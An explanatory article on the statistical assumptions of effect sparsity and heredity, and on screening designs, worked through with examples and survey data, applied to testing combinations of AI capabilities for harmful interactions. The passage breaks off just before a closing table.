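# Effect sparsity and heredity assumptions in the search for dangerous combinations of AI capabilities

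## What do effect sparsity and effect heredity assume?

Statisticians assume effect sparsity and effect heredity when an experiment has too many possible combinations of conditions to test them all. Sparsity is the assumption that only a few of the possible effects matter. Heredity is the assumption that two conditions interact only if at least one of them also matters on its own. A stricter form requires that both do. Both ideas come from the design of agricultural and industrial experiments. They are relevant to AI safety because people who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities also have too few test runs to cover every combination.

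Suppose an evaluator has a list of 20 capabilities that a system may have or lack, such as browsing the web, running code or keeping a memory between sessions. That gives $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 combinations (own calculation). Running each one once for one minute would take just under two years (own calculation), and a single run reveals very little about a harm that occurs only occasionally. So the evaluator has to leave nearly all the combinations untested, and the choice of which ones to skip depends on some belief about what would have happened in them.

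### One example, two sets of numbers

In the vocabulary of experimental design, a *factor* is something an experimenter sets to different levels, here usually a capability or tool that is off or on. The *response* is the outcome the experimenter measures, here usually the rate or severity of a harmful result. Take two factors, A and B, and let the response be the number of harmful results in some fixed number of trials. With made-up numbers, the four possible combinations might look like this:

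| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 10 | 30 |
| A on | 20 | 60 |

One way to read the table is to start from the corner where everything is off. The *solo effect* of a factor is the change in response when only that factor is turned on. For A it is 20 − 10 = 10, and for B it is 30 − 10 = 20. If the two effects added up, the system with both would score 10 + 10 + 20 = 40, but it scores 60. The remaining 20 is the *interaction*, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects (own calculations).

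Statisticians who run factorial experiments, in which several factors vary together, usually read the table differently, by averaging A's effect over all the settings of the other factors. Switching A on adds 10 when B is off and 30 when B is on, so the *main effect* of A is 20. Switching B on adds 20 or 40, so its main effect is 30. Wu (2018), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, defines the interaction as half the difference between the two conditional effects of A, and traces this definition to Ronald Fisher's 1935 treatise on experiments. The interaction here is (30 − 10)/2 = 10, and starting from B gives the same answer, (40 − 20)/2 = 10 (own calculations).

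| Effect | Measured from the all-off baseline | Averaged over the other factor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 30 |
| Interaction AB | 20 | 10 |

Both columns correctly describe the same four responses, and either one, together with one reference level, is enough to recover all four. They differ because the averaged main effect of A includes A's effect when B is on. The averaged main effects of A and B each include half of the extra 20 that appears when both are on, and the averaged interaction is half its baseline size.

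The choice of coding can change the conclusion. In the averaged column, both main effects are larger than the interaction. In the baseline column, the interaction is twice the size of A's effect and equal to B's. An evaluator who switches on one capability at a time measures solo effects, but the textbook assumptions about interactions concern main effects. A factor that acts only in combination with others can have a solo effect of zero and a large main effect, so a rule that is safe to apply to main effects may be unsafe to apply to solo effects.

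### The model and its assumptions

With more than two factors, experimenters write the response as a sum of terms:

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} x_i x_j + \sum_{i<j<k} \beta_{ijk} x_i x_j x_k + \dots + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the response, $x_i$ is the setting of factor $i$, each $\beta$ is a coefficient and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The single-factor terms represent each factor's separate effect, and the products of two or three settings represent the two-factor and three-factor interactions. There is a three-factor interaction ABC when the size of the AB interaction depends on whether C is on.

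The two readings of the example correspond to two ways of coding "off" and "on" as numbers. With 0 for off and 1 for on, the model is $y = 10 + 10x_A + 20x_B + 20x_Ax_B$, and the coefficients are the solo effects and the baseline interaction. With −1 for off and +1 for on, the model is $y = 30 + 10x_A + 15x_B + 5x_Ax_B$, and the coefficients are half the averaged effects, because switching a factor on now raises its value by two units instead of one (own calculations).

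For 20 factors, the model has 20 single-factor terms, 190 two-factor terms and 1,140 three-factor terms. With the constant and all the larger terms, up to the one that involves all 20 factors, the number of coefficients is again 1,048,576 (own calculation). The model alone therefore does not reduce the work. Any reduction has to come from assumptions about which coefficients are small enough to ignore.

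Effect sparsity, the broadest of these assumptions, holds that only a few effects are *active*, meaning large enough to distinguish from noise. Box and Meyer (1985) postulated in *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs* that a small proportion of effects are active and the rest are inert. They likened this to the thinking behind the Pareto diagram, a chart that quality engineers use to identify the few causes that lead to most problems.

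They also distinguished effect sparsity from *factor* sparsity, where only a few factors matter but those few may combine in any way. If three capabilities out of 20 matter, they have seven possible effects: three main effects, three two-factor interactions and one three-factor interaction (own calculation). Factor sparsity doesn't specify which of the seven are active. It also doesn't specify which three capabilities matter, and identifying them is the harder problem.

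One could ask experts to name the likely interactions in advance. Box and Meyer reanalysed a Japanese railway welding experiment whose planners had done this. Its nine factors had 36 possible two-factor interactions, and the planners allowed for four and treated the other 32 as negligible. But Box and Meyer argued that an investigator who needs an experiment to find out which main effects matter can hardly know beforehand which interactions matter.

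Statisticians therefore add general assumptions about where active effects tend to lie. *Effect hierarchy* is the assumption that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, and two-factor interactions larger than three-factor ones. It concerns typical sizes, so one large interaction does not refute it. Chipman (1994), in *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors*, puts the simple terms first because, if the model is only an approximation, its first-order terms give a straight-line approximation, while the higher-order terms are more complex and less stable.

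*Effect heredity* ties each interaction to its "parents", the main effects of the factors that make it up, and it has two forms. Under *strong heredity* an interaction can be active only if the main effects of all its factors are active. Under *weak heredity* a two-factor interaction can be active only if at least one of its factors has an active main effect. Haris, Witten and Simon (2018), in *Convex Modeling of Interactions with Strong Heredity*, put this in terms of the coefficients. If $\beta_{AB} \neq 0$, strong heredity requires that $\beta_A \neq 0$ and $\beta_B \neq 0$, and weak heredity requires that at least one of the two is nonzero. For a pair AB there are four cases:

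| Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Can AB be active under weak heredity? | Under strong heredity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Yes | Yes |
| Active | Inactive | Yes | No |
| Inactive | Active | Yes | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | No | No |

An experiment on the fatigue life of repaired titanium castings is a real example of the middle rows. The original analysis considered only main effects. A later analysis, which Wu describes, chose a model with the main effect of a factor F and the interaction FG, but no main effect of G. Adding FG to F raised the share of variation explained from 45% to 90%. The resulting model satisfies weak heredity but not strong heredity.

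Heredity requires more terms for a three-factor interaction. According to the documentation of the statistical software JMP (2026), a model with the term ABC satisfies strong heredity only if it also contains A, B, C, AB, AC and BC. Weak heredity requires only one chain of terms leading up to ABC, such as B and then BC.

How much do these rules cut down? Chipman derived formulas for the number of models that survive when an analyst considers $m$ main effects and all their two-factor interactions. Under strong heredity the number is

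$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{m}{i} 2^{\binom{i}{2}}$$

because, once $i$ main effects are active, each pair among those $i$ factors may or may not interact. With five factors there are 32,768 models in all. Weak heredity leaves 12,625 of them and strong heredity leaves 1,450 (own calculations from Chipman's formulas). The strong form buys a far smaller search, at the price of excluding many more of the ways in which the world might be arranged.

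Whether a model satisfies heredity can also depend on how the factors are coded, and Chipman showed that the weak and strong forms differ in this respect. Suppose that A alone adds 10 to a baseline of 10, B alone adds nothing, and the pair together adds a further 20, so that the responses to neither, A, B and both are 10, 20, 10 and 40. Measured from the baseline, the model contains A and AB but not B, so it satisfies only weak heredity. Averaged over the other factor, the effects are A 20, B 10 and AB 10, so the model also satisfies strong heredity (own calculations). A model that includes terms for both parents keeps the same list of terms under either coding. JMP attributes this stability to heredity in general, but Chipman's argument establishes it only for the strong form. Even under strong heredity, whether a particular main effect is zero can depend on the coding.

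### Where the assumptions came from

Lei, Ramdas and Fithian (2017), in *STAR*, trace the idea of heredity to Frank Yates's 1937 work on factorial experiments. They treat John Nelder's 1977 marginality principle as equivalent to strong heredity, but Nelder had a different motive, which was to have models that people could interpret. An interaction is awkward to explain without its main effects, and many analysts put the missing terms back for that reason alone.

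The phrase "effect sparsity" comes from George Box and Daniel Meyer. Later writers usually cite their 1986 paper, but the idea already appears under that name in their 1984 paper, *Analyzing Two-Level Fractional Factorial Experiments for Possible Dispersion Effects*.

Michael Hamada and Jeff Wu introduced the term "heredity" in 1992, in *Analysis of designed experiments with complex aliasing*. Wu later recalled that they wanted to estimate interactions from small experiments that most statisticians used only for main effects, but there were too many candidate models. The number can approach a million for 11 factors in 12 runs. In 1990 they thought of using heredity to discard most of the models. Hamada tried it on the data, and by the next day the results were much cleaner. Chipman, who introduced the names "strong" and "weak" heredity in work published in 1996, notes that Hamada and Wu's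 "effect heredity" was the weak form.

Effect sparsity and effect heredity are working assumptions, and the linear model implies neither of them. Haris and colleagues say that imposing heredity makes models easier to interpret, gives tests more statistical power and simplifies experiments. These benefits would appeal to an analyst just as much if heredity often failed. JMP instead appeals to observational evidence that factors with small main effects tend not to have significant interactions. Researchers can check how often that pattern holds, and it may well hold in one field but not in another.

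Chipman gives a case where heredity fails. Atmospheric scientists use relations of the form $Y = A\exp(BC)$. Taking logarithms gives $\log Y = \log A + BC$, in which B and C interact but neither has a term of its own. In *The Hierarchy Principle in Designed Industrial Experiments*, Vining, Montgomery and colleagues (2005) object more generally to the requirement that a model with an interaction also include its lower-order terms. (They call this requirement "hierarchy", which here does not mean the assumption about sizes.) They call it arbitrary and argue that it may often lead to an inferior model, since models from designed experiments mostly summarise data and do not describe a mechanism.

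Chipman's remedy is to treat the rule as a degree of belief. The analyst gives an interaction without active parents a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being active, rather than zero, so overwhelming data can overturn the presumption that it is inactive. This is sensible for choosing a model after the runs are finished, but it helps less in deciding which runs to make, because a combination that nobody tests produces no data.

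An evaluator of AI systems is in that position. With 20 capabilities and a budget of perhaps a few hundred runs, a natural approach is to test each capability alone, keep the few that produce a noticeable response, and use the remaining runs to test combinations of those. If heredity holds for the effects the evaluator has measured, this approach misses little. But it would miss a harmful combination if none of its members produced a noticeable response alone.

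## How do screening experiments use these assumptions?

Testing capabilities one at a time and then combining the few that have an effect is a crude form of two-stage screening. Statisticians use a better version that varies all the factors at once in the first stage. A *screening design* is a small set of test runs meant to find the few important factors among many. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) describes the usual plan, in which a first experiment identifies the active factors and follow-up experiments estimate a detailed model of those factors alone.

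### The two stages

For the same 20 capabilities, the evaluator might use 24 settings of the system in stage one, chosen so that each capability is on in 12 of them and off in the other 12. The estimate of A's main effect is the average response with A on minus the average with A off. Within each of these two groups, every other capability is on six times and off six times, so the other main effects cancel out. Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published a large collection of such designs in 1946. For many numbers of runs that are multiples of four, their designs handle up to one factor fewer than the number of runs.

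If the evaluator tests each capability alone against a baseline, with one run each, every estimate uses only two runs, whereas here every estimate uses all 24. With equal noise in each run, the estimates here have one-twelfth the variance of those from one-at-a-time testing (own calculation).

Suppose that five capabilities show a main effect. The evaluator drops the other 15 and tests these five in stage two. Five factors have 32 combinations, but a well-chosen half of them (16) is enough to estimate the five main effects and all ten two-factor interactions, provided that larger interactions are negligible. The two stages together take 24 + 16 = 40 settings, out of a possible 1,048,576 (own calculation). Each setting may need many repeated trials if the harm is rare.

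Sparsity keeps stage two small. If ten factors survived instead of five, there would be 45 pairs to study instead of 10. Heredity justifies dropping the other factors, and the table shows how much the screening depends on this assumption (own calculations).

| Pair of capabilities | Number of pairs | Does stage two study it? | Which form of heredity allows it to interact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both survived stage one | 10 | Yes | Strong and weak |
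| One survived | 75 | No | Weak only |
| Neither survived | 105 | No | Neither |
| All pairs | 190 | | |

Under strong heredity, the 180 pairs left out of stage two have no active interactions, so the evaluator misses nothing by skipping them. Under weak heredity, 85 pairs could have active interactions, and the standard second stage tests only ten of them. If the evaluator leaves the dropped capabilities off, no run in stage two contains any of the other 75 pairs. Woods and Lewis write that main-effects screening relies on "a firm belief in *strong effect heredity*", and they cite industrial evidence that this belief can be wrong.

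Dropping an active factor is also a worse mistake than keeping an inactive one. An inactive factor adds a few runs to stage two, which will probably expose the error. But nobody investigates a dropped factor any further, so, as Woods and Lewis note, experimenters often care more about catching every active factor than about avoiding false alarms.

### How an interaction can mislead the first stage

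Under strong heredity, the parents of an active interaction have active main effects, but stage one can still estimate those effects incorrectly because of *aliasing*. Aliasing is the mixing of two effects in a design, so that the data from its runs can't fully separate them.

Woods and Lewis give a small example with four factors in eight runs, half of the 16 possible combinations. With on and off coded as +1 and −1, the design sets D equal to the product of A, B and C, so the product of A and B equals the product of C and D in every run. An AB interaction and a CD interaction would therefore produce the same pattern in the responses, and the experiment can estimate only their sum. Repeating the same eight runs would not separate them. Wu mentions that the ambiguity can be resolved by background knowledge that one of the two effects is negligible, or by a follow-up experiment designed to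 separate them. Analysts often use heredity in place of the background knowledge. If A and B have main effects and C and D do not, they attribute the combined effect to AB.

Full aliasing of this kind is at least easy to describe. The best-known Plackett–Burman design has 12 runs for 11 factors, and its aliasing is partial. Eleven factors form 55 pairs, and each factor belongs to ten of them. The estimate of each main effect picks up a fraction of every one of the other 45 interactions. If interactions among three or more factors are zero, the expected value of the estimated coefficient for factor $i$ is

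$$E(\hat\beta_i) = \beta_i + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\substack{j<k \\ j,k \neq i}} s_{ijk}\,\beta_{jk}$$

where each $s_{ijk}$ is +1 or −1, depending on the design. Lin and Draper, in *Generating alias relationships for two-level Plackett and Burman designs*, call the alias relationships "extremely complicated" whenever the number of runs is a multiple of four but not a power of two.

For example, suppose that 11 capabilities, A to K, are under test and only an interaction between A and B affects the response. The response is 45 when A and B have the same setting (both on or both off) and 15 when they differ. Switching either one on adds 30 when the other is on and subtracts 30 when the other is off, so neither has a main effect. The interaction is half the difference between those two effects, which is 30. The table below shows the settings of four of the 11 factors in each of the 12 runs. The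 settings come from the design in *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (Xu, Phoa and Wong, 2008), and the responses are made up.

| Run | A | B | C | F | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | Off | On | 45 |
| 2 | On | Off | On | Off | 15 |
| 3 | Off | On | On | Off | 15 |
| 4 | On | On | On | Off | 45 |
| 5 | On | On | Off | On | 45 |
| 6 | On | Off | Off | Off | 15 |
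| 7 | Off | Off | Off | On | 45 |
| 8 | Off | Off | On | On | 45 |
| 9 | Off | On | Off | Off | 15 |
| 10 | On | Off | On | On | 15 |
| 11 | Off | On | On | On | 15 |
| 12 | Off | Off | Off | Off | 45 |

The six runs with A on average 30, and so do the six with A off, so the estimated main effect of A is zero. The same goes for B. Up to this point the estimates are correct. But among the six runs with C on, A and B happen to match in only two, while among the six with C off they match in four. The averages are 25 and 35, and C, which does nothing at all, appears to have a main effect of −10. F has the opposite imbalance and appears to have an effect of +10. Going through all 11 columns gives the following (own calculations):

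| Factors | True main effect | Estimated main effect |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 0 |
| C, D, E, G, H, K | 0 | −10 |
| F, I, J | 0 | +10 |

This confirms the coefficient in the formula. The interaction of 30 does not change the estimates for A and B, but it raises or lowers each of the other nine by a third of its size, or 10. An evaluator who trusted these estimates would drop only A and B, the two capabilities that matter.

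Nine equal effects out of 11 would look odd to anyone who expects sparsity, but noise would scatter the estimates, and the evaluator might keep only the largest few. A good fit would not expose the error either, because in this design a model with only the nine false main effects reproduces all 12 responses exactly (own calculation), as does a model with only the AB interaction.

When several effects are active, the contamination can inflate or shrink an estimate. Woods and Lewis call the first *amalgamation*, which can make an inactive factor appear active, and the second *cancellation*. If F in the example had a true main effect of −10, the +10 from AB would cancel it, and F would appear inactive.

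The example requires A and B to have exactly no effect on average, which is rather unusual. A more natural example for dangerous capabilities is a harm that occurs only when both are on. If the response is 40 in that case and zero otherwise, the same 12 runs give estimated main effects of 20 for A and 20 for B, and about 6.7 in either direction for the other nine (own calculations). The screen works here because A and B stand out clearly. Testing the 11 capabilities one at a time, with a baseline, also takes 12 runs, but all 12 responses would be zero. Much of the danger that people associate with heredity failing comes from measuring solo effects. A factorial first stage removes a good part of that danger, but not the part that comes from small or cancelling main effects.

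### The Hamada–Wu procedure

In *Analysis of designed experiments with complex aliasing*, Hamada and Wu argued that partial aliasing also has an advantage. No analysis can separate two effects that are fully aliased, but if they overlap by only a third, the data contain information about each. Sparsity and heredity can then shorten the list of candidate models enough to use that information.

Xu and colleagues lay out the procedure in three steps:

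1. Estimate the main effects, along with any interactions that the design does not mix with them, and select the significant ones.
2. Consider the effects selected so far together with every two-factor interaction that has at least one of them as a parent. Add terms one at a time for as long as they improve the fit significantly.
3. Consider the effects now selected together with all the main effects, and select again in the same way.

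The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model stops changing. The traditional analysis ends at step 1.

The experiment on repaired titanium castings shows how a screen on main effects can miss an interaction. It was a 12-run Plackett–Burman experiment on seven factors, and the chosen model contained F and the interaction FG but not G. The original analysts kept F and, with much weaker support, D. Their model explained 59% of the variation, but its coefficient for D, −0.258, had the opposite sign from earlier work. A second stage built on F and D would have studied the pair FD instead of FG. G's own coefficient is only about 0.09, a fifth of F's (own calculation from the published data), so a screen on main effects would have dropped it.

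The Hamada–Wu procedure needs only one active parent. Once F has passed step 1, step 2 considers the six pairs that contain F, including FG, which has a coefficient of −0.459. The model with F and FG fits far better and also accounts for the odd sign of D's estimate. In this design, the estimate for D includes a third of FG, or −0.153, which is more than half of the −0.258 that the original analysts found (own calculation). The remainder is small enough that D may have no effect, or even a slight positive one. Xu and colleagues add that the FG interaction agreed with the engineering knowledge the original experimenters reported.

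This is an impressive result from 12 runs, but it depended on using the weak form of heredity and on F being active. In the made-up case where only AB matters, step 1 selects some of the nine false main effects, and step 2 admits only pairs that contain at least one of those, which excludes AB. AB could enter only if A or B entered first. Other interactions are eligible because they have false parents. Hamada and Wu said that the strategy works well when both sparsity and heredity hold and the overlap between aliased effects is small to moderate.

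Adding terms one at a time has a second weakness, whether or not heredity holds. Yu and Joseph (2024), in *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote*, point out that the procedure can miss important effects because it explores only some of the eligible models. They propose an automatic method that also builds in heredity, by capping the weight of an interaction according to the weights of its parents. The cap is the smaller of the two parental weights under strong heredity and their sum under weak heredity. They also show that a heredity constraint alone does not guarantee that a method will find the true effects. In a toy example on a 12-run design, the true response was $20A + 10AB + 5AC$, which satisfies weak heredity. An older method with the weak-heredity constraint found A but missed both interactions because its starting estimates were poor.

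The 12-run design is informative once the active factors are known. Any three of its columns contain all eight combinations of the three factors. With any four columns, an analyst can estimate all four main effects and all six two-factor interactions, if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Finding the active factors is hard, but an experimenter who has correctly found three or four may not need a second experiment.

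### Probabilities in place of a rule

The Hamada–Wu procedure treats heredity as an entry requirement. Chipman replaced the requirement with probabilities. In his Bayesian version the analyst first assigns each main effect a probability of being active. The probability that an interaction AB is active then depends only on its own two parents:

| Parents of AB | Probability that AB is active | Strong heredity | Weak heredity |
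|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | $p_{11}$ | Positive | Positive |
| Only A active | $p_{10}$ | 0 | Positive |
| Only B active | $p_{01}$ | 0 | Positive |
| Neither active | $p_{00}$ | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives each possible model a prior probability, which the data then raise or lower. There are usually too many models to list, so a computer samples them at random, drawing the more probable ones more often.

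Chipman's formulas for the number of permitted models put the saving in general terms. In the formula for strong heredity, given earlier, the exponent is $i(i-1)/2$, the number of pairs among $i$ active factors. For weak heredity the number of models is

$$ \sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{m}{i} 2^{\,mi - i(i+1)/2}$$

because every pair with at least one active factor may now interact. For $m = 20$ and $i = 5$ the exponents are 10 and 85, the same counts as in the screening example. Once the five active factors are fixed, then, strong heredity leaves $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible patterns of interactions. Weak heredity leaves $2^{85}$, or about $4 \times 10^{25}$, and with no rule at all there are $2^{190}$ (own calculations). By this measure weak heredity is a huge reduction that still leaves a hopelessly large search, and it needs a good deal of help from sparsity.

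The relaxed form, in which $p_{00}$ is small but not zero, matters in the made-up AB experiment. Two models fit those data perfectly, one with AB alone and one with nine main effects. Sparsity favours the AB model because it has a single term, but strict heredity excludes it because AB has no active parent. Suppose the analyst gives each main effect a probability of 0.25 and each interaction a probability of 0.25 with two active parents, 0.10 with one and 0.01 with none. The prior probability of the AB model is then about 24 million times that of the model with nine main effects (own calculation). The penalty of 0.01 for having no active parents is small compared with the improbability of nine separate active factors.

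Under the same illustrative probabilities, a pair of capabilities that survived stage one of the 20-capability screen is 25 times as likely to interact as a pair of dropped capabilities, which is consistent with heredity. The expected number of interactions in each class also depends on how many pairs it contains.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Chance that each interacts | Expected active interactions |
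|---|---|---|---|
| Both survived | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| One survived | 75 | 0.10 | 7.5 |
| Neither survived | 105 | 0.01 | 1.05 |

With these numbers, stage two would examine fewer than a quarter of the existing interactions. If the pairs are independent, the chance that at least one pair of dropped capabilities interacts is about 65% (own calculations). The probabilities are invented, so these results don't describe any real system. They show that "interactions mostly involve active factors" can be true pair by pair even when most interactions lie outside the set that a two-stage screen examines. Whether that happens depends on the actual values of $p_{01}$ and $p_{00}$, which would have to be measured.

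The main practical complaint about the Bayesian approach is that the analyst has to choose those values. Yu and Joseph object that the approach has several tuning parameters to specify and is slow to compute.

### Heredity in current methods

*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, July 2026) applies strong heredity both in choosing the runs and in analysing the results. A neural network, trained on thousands of simulated experiments, chooses each run based on the earlier results. When the runs are finished, a separate statistical procedure calculates the probability that each factor and each interaction is active. The network and the procedure both give an interaction a probability of zero unless both of its parent factors are active.

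Lejeune Herman and colleagues call strong heredity "a modelling assumption" and describe the reduction it brings as critical for scaling the method up. For 15 factors there are 120 possible main effects and two-factor interactions, and heredity cuts the number of possible patterns of active effects from $2^{120}$ to about $2^{105}$. This reduction is modest because nearly all of the remaining patterns have nearly every factor active. Combining heredity with sparsity gives a much larger reduction. If only three of the 15 factors are active, only three of the 105 pairs can interact (own calculation).

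Lejeune Herman and colleagues report that the trained system also rediscovers two-stage screening, using the early runs to find likely active factors and the later ones to test pairs among them. They compared it with the best fixed design under the same assumptions, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses active effects or reports inactive ones as active. With six factors and 14 runs, the trained system scored 0.55 for interactions and the fixed design scored 0.48. With four or eight factors, the two were statistically indistinguishable.

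The data in these comparisons were simulated under strong heredity, so the scores measure how well the method works when its assumption is correct. One robustness test removed this restriction from the simulated data, and the F1 score barely changed, from 0.276 to 0.278. But that score covers only main effects, in a setting where few interactions were active. It does not show how many interactions without active parents the method would miss. The method assigns every such interaction a probability of zero, so it could not report one however strong the evidence.

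Analysts also use heredity to judge models after fitting them. *A New Analysis Strategy for Designs With Complex Aliasing* (2020) shows that different algorithms select different models from the same aliased data, and it counts heredity as an advantage of the proposed method, whose model obeys it where a rival's does not. This is a reasonable way to choose between models that fit about equally well. However, it makes published models from small screening experiments poor evidence for heredity, since analysts may have used heredity to pick them. A fair test needs experiments with enough runs to estimate the interactions whether or not their parents are active.

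## How often do the assumptions hold where they have been checked?

*Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, 2006) tested the assumptions on 46 published experiments with 113 measured responses in total. In each experiment, the researchers had run every combination of a few two-level factors. Such a *full factorial* experiment has no aliasing, so an analyst does not need to assume heredity to choose between models.

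| Type of effect | Share active |
|---|---|
| Main effects | 41% |
| Two-factor interactions | 11% |
| Three-factor interactions | 6.8% |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives 7.4% for two-factor interactions and 2.2% for three-factor ones, so at least one version is wrong. In both versions, main effects are active much more often than two-factor interactions, and two-factor interactions more often than three-factor ones. *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, a later survey by Weese, Ockuly and colleagues, reports that Li and colleagues also found the median main effect to be about four times as large as the median two-factor interaction. Both results support effect hierarchy, and Woods and Lewis describe the evidence for it from physical experiments as substantial.

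The support for sparsity is more mixed. An experiment with five factors has 25 possible effects that involve at most three factors. At the rates in the table, about four of them, two main effects and two interactions, would be active (own calculation). That is a small share of the effects, but 41% of the main effects are active, so an evaluator could not expect to discard nearly all the factors after a first look.

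For heredity, Li and colleagues counted how often a pair of factors interacted, depending on its parents:

| Parents of the pair | Share of such pairs with an active interaction |
|---|---|
| Both active | 33% |
| One active | 4.5% |
| Neither active | 0.48% |

A pair with two active parents was about seven times as likely to interact as a pair with one, and about 69 times as likely as a pair with none (own calculations). As a tendency, then, heredity is strong. The three rates are also measured values for Chipman's probabilities $p_{11}$, $p_{10}$ (with $p_{01}$) and $p_{00}$, which the screening example with 20 capabilities had to invent. Suppose again that five capabilities survive the first stage:

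| Pair | Number of pairs | Chance that each interacts | Expected active interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both survived | 10 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| One survived | 75 | 0.045 | 3.4 |
| Neither survived | 105 | 0.0048 | 0.5 |

With the measured rates, the second stage would still examine only a little under half of the active interactions, though this is up from less than a quarter with the invented probabilities. The chance that at least one pair of dropped capabilities interacts falls from about 65% to about 40% (own calculations, assuming that pairs are independent).

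Li and colleagues also found that most active two-factor interactions were synergistic, meaning that when the researchers set the factors so that their main effects raised the response, the interaction usually raised it further. If the response is a rate of harm, an evaluator who adds up the separate effects would then tend to underestimate the combined effect. Weese and colleagues used a different definition and found no such tendency. In their sample, 28% of the interactions had the same sign as both parent main effects, 28% had the opposite sign to both, and in the remaining 44% the parents had different signs. The direction of an interaction therefore seems less predictable than whether its parents are active.

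### How the experiments got into the survey

A full factorial with ten factors takes 1,024 runs, so researchers use full factorials only for short lists of factors. They choose the factors they expect to matter, which raises the share of active main effects. Some researchers will also have run a screening experiment first and dropped every factor without a visible main effect. If a dropped factor acts only through an interaction, the survey misses that interaction, and heredity looks more reliable than it is.

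Other kinds of selection work in the opposite direction. A researcher who expects no interactions has little reason to run every combination, so full factorials may come disproportionately from processes with interactions. Journals also tend to publish experiments with clear results, which probably raises the number of active effects of every kind. The 113 responses are also not independent, because responses measured on the same runs tend to be correlated.

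An inactive effect is also not necessarily zero. Some pairs without active parents probably have parents with small real effects that a larger experiment would have detected. This matters less for screening than for judging whether heredity is true of the underlying process, because a screen also misses small effects and usually has fewer runs.

### What a heredity screen would miss

The most important difference between these experiments and a list of AI capabilities may be the share of factors that matter. Researchers studying short lists of familiar process settings found that 41% of the settings were active. An evaluator who lists every capability that might contribute to some harm would expect a lower share.

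Let $a$ be the share of main effects that are active, and assume that one factor's being active says nothing about another's. Then the share of active pairs that break strong heredity is

$$\frac{2a(1-a)\,p_{10} + (1-a)^2\,p_{00}}{a^2\,p_{11} + 2a(1-a)\,p_{10} + (1-a)^2\,p_{00}}$$

For the share that breaks weak heredity, only the second term of the numerator counts.

With $a$ = 0.41, about 17% of all pairs have two active parents, 48% have one and 35% have none. Multiplying these shares by the measured rates gives an active interaction in 7.9% of all pairs, made up of 5.5% with two active parents, 2.2% with one and 0.17% with none. So about 30% of active interactions break strong heredity, and about 2% break weak heredity. The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of $a$ and shows how many interactions to expect among the 190 pairs of 20 capabilities (own calculations).

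| Main effects active | Active pairs with both parents active | With one | With neither | Active pairs expected among 190 | Of these, missed under strong heredity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 70% | 28% | 2% | 15.0 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 51% | 42% | 7% | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 22% | 53% | 25% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 9% | 45% | 46% | 1.8 | 1.6 |

With 10% of main effects active, about 78% of active interactions break strong heredity and about 25% break even the weak form. The sparser the main effects, the larger the share of interactions that lack active parents, even though the chance of interacting, given the parents, is the same in every row. When few factors are active, pairs of active factors are very rare because their number falls with the square of $a$. The other pairs are then so numerous that they account for a larger share of the interactions, despite their small chance of interacting.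 When fewer than about 24% of main effects are active, most active interactions break strong heredity (own calculation).

Sparsity reduces the number of tests a screen needs, but it also weakens the argument for following up only on the capabilities that pass it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a heredity-based screen has found most of the interactions just because few capabilities are active.

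The last column qualifies this, because the screen misses fewer interactions as main effects become sparser. However, the number missed falls only from 4.5 to 1.6, while the number found drops from 10.5 to about 0.2. An engineer who wants to improve a process may not mind, because the interactions found are still useful. But someone who wants to know whether any dangerous combination exists can reach the wrong answer if the screen misses a single pair.

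The calculation assumes that factors are active independently of each other, but active factors probably cluster in certain experiments, because nearly everything matters in some processes and hardly anything does in others. Clustering creates more pairs with two active parents, which might explain why Li and colleagues' text and table give different shares of active pairs. Under independence, their conditional rates imply that 7.9% of pairs are active, close to the 7.4% in the text. The table's 11% would require about 30% of pairs to have two active parents, instead of 17%. Only about 11% of active pairs would then break strong heredity, instead of 30% (own calculations).

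The other assumption is that the conditional rates stay the same as main effects become sparser. Nobody measured them in a setting where 10% of factors were active. A long list may contain many capabilities that are unrelated to the harm and would not interact with anything. If $p_{00}$ were a tenth of the measured value, then with 10% of main effects active, the share of active pairs that break weak heredity would fall from 25% to about 3%. The share that break strong heredity would fall only from 78% to 72% (own calculations). The conclusion about strong heredity therefore depends mainly on the 4.5% rate, while the conclusion about weak heredity depends on $p_{00}$, which is so low that 46 experiments can only give a rough estimate of it.

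### Response-surface experiments and industrial practice

In a 2017 study, Weese and colleagues surveyed a different kind of experiment, the *response-surface* experiment, in which researchers set each factor to three or more levels so that they can fit curves as well as straight lines, usually to find the best settings for a process. These experiments can estimate all the main effects and two-factor interactions, plus a *quadratic* effect for each factor, which measures how sharply the response bends as the factor changes. Weese and colleagues searched the literature from 1990 to 2014, found 24,286 candidate articles, and drew a random sample that yielded 134 papers with 263 responses. The experiments had between two and seven factors.

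They used two definitions of an active effect. The looser one was an ordinary significance test, which flags 5% of inert effects as active. The stricter one adjusted the test to limit the share of flagged effects that are inert.

| Type of effect | Active, ordinary test | Active, adjusted test |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 58% | 52% |
| Two-factor interactions | 21% | 16% |
| Quadratic effects | 45% | 38% |

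These shares are higher than those Li and colleagues found. Researchers tend to run response-surface experiments late, on factors they already know are important, and 48 of the 134 papers mentioned an earlier screening experiment. Hierarchy also holds here, with the median main effect about 3.7 times as large as the median interaction (own calculation), close to the ratio of four in the earlier survey.

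On heredity, Weese and colleagues reported the parents of each active interaction, whereas Li and colleagues reported the chance of an interaction given its parents. The calculation above converts the earlier figures to the later form, so the two surveys can stand side by side:

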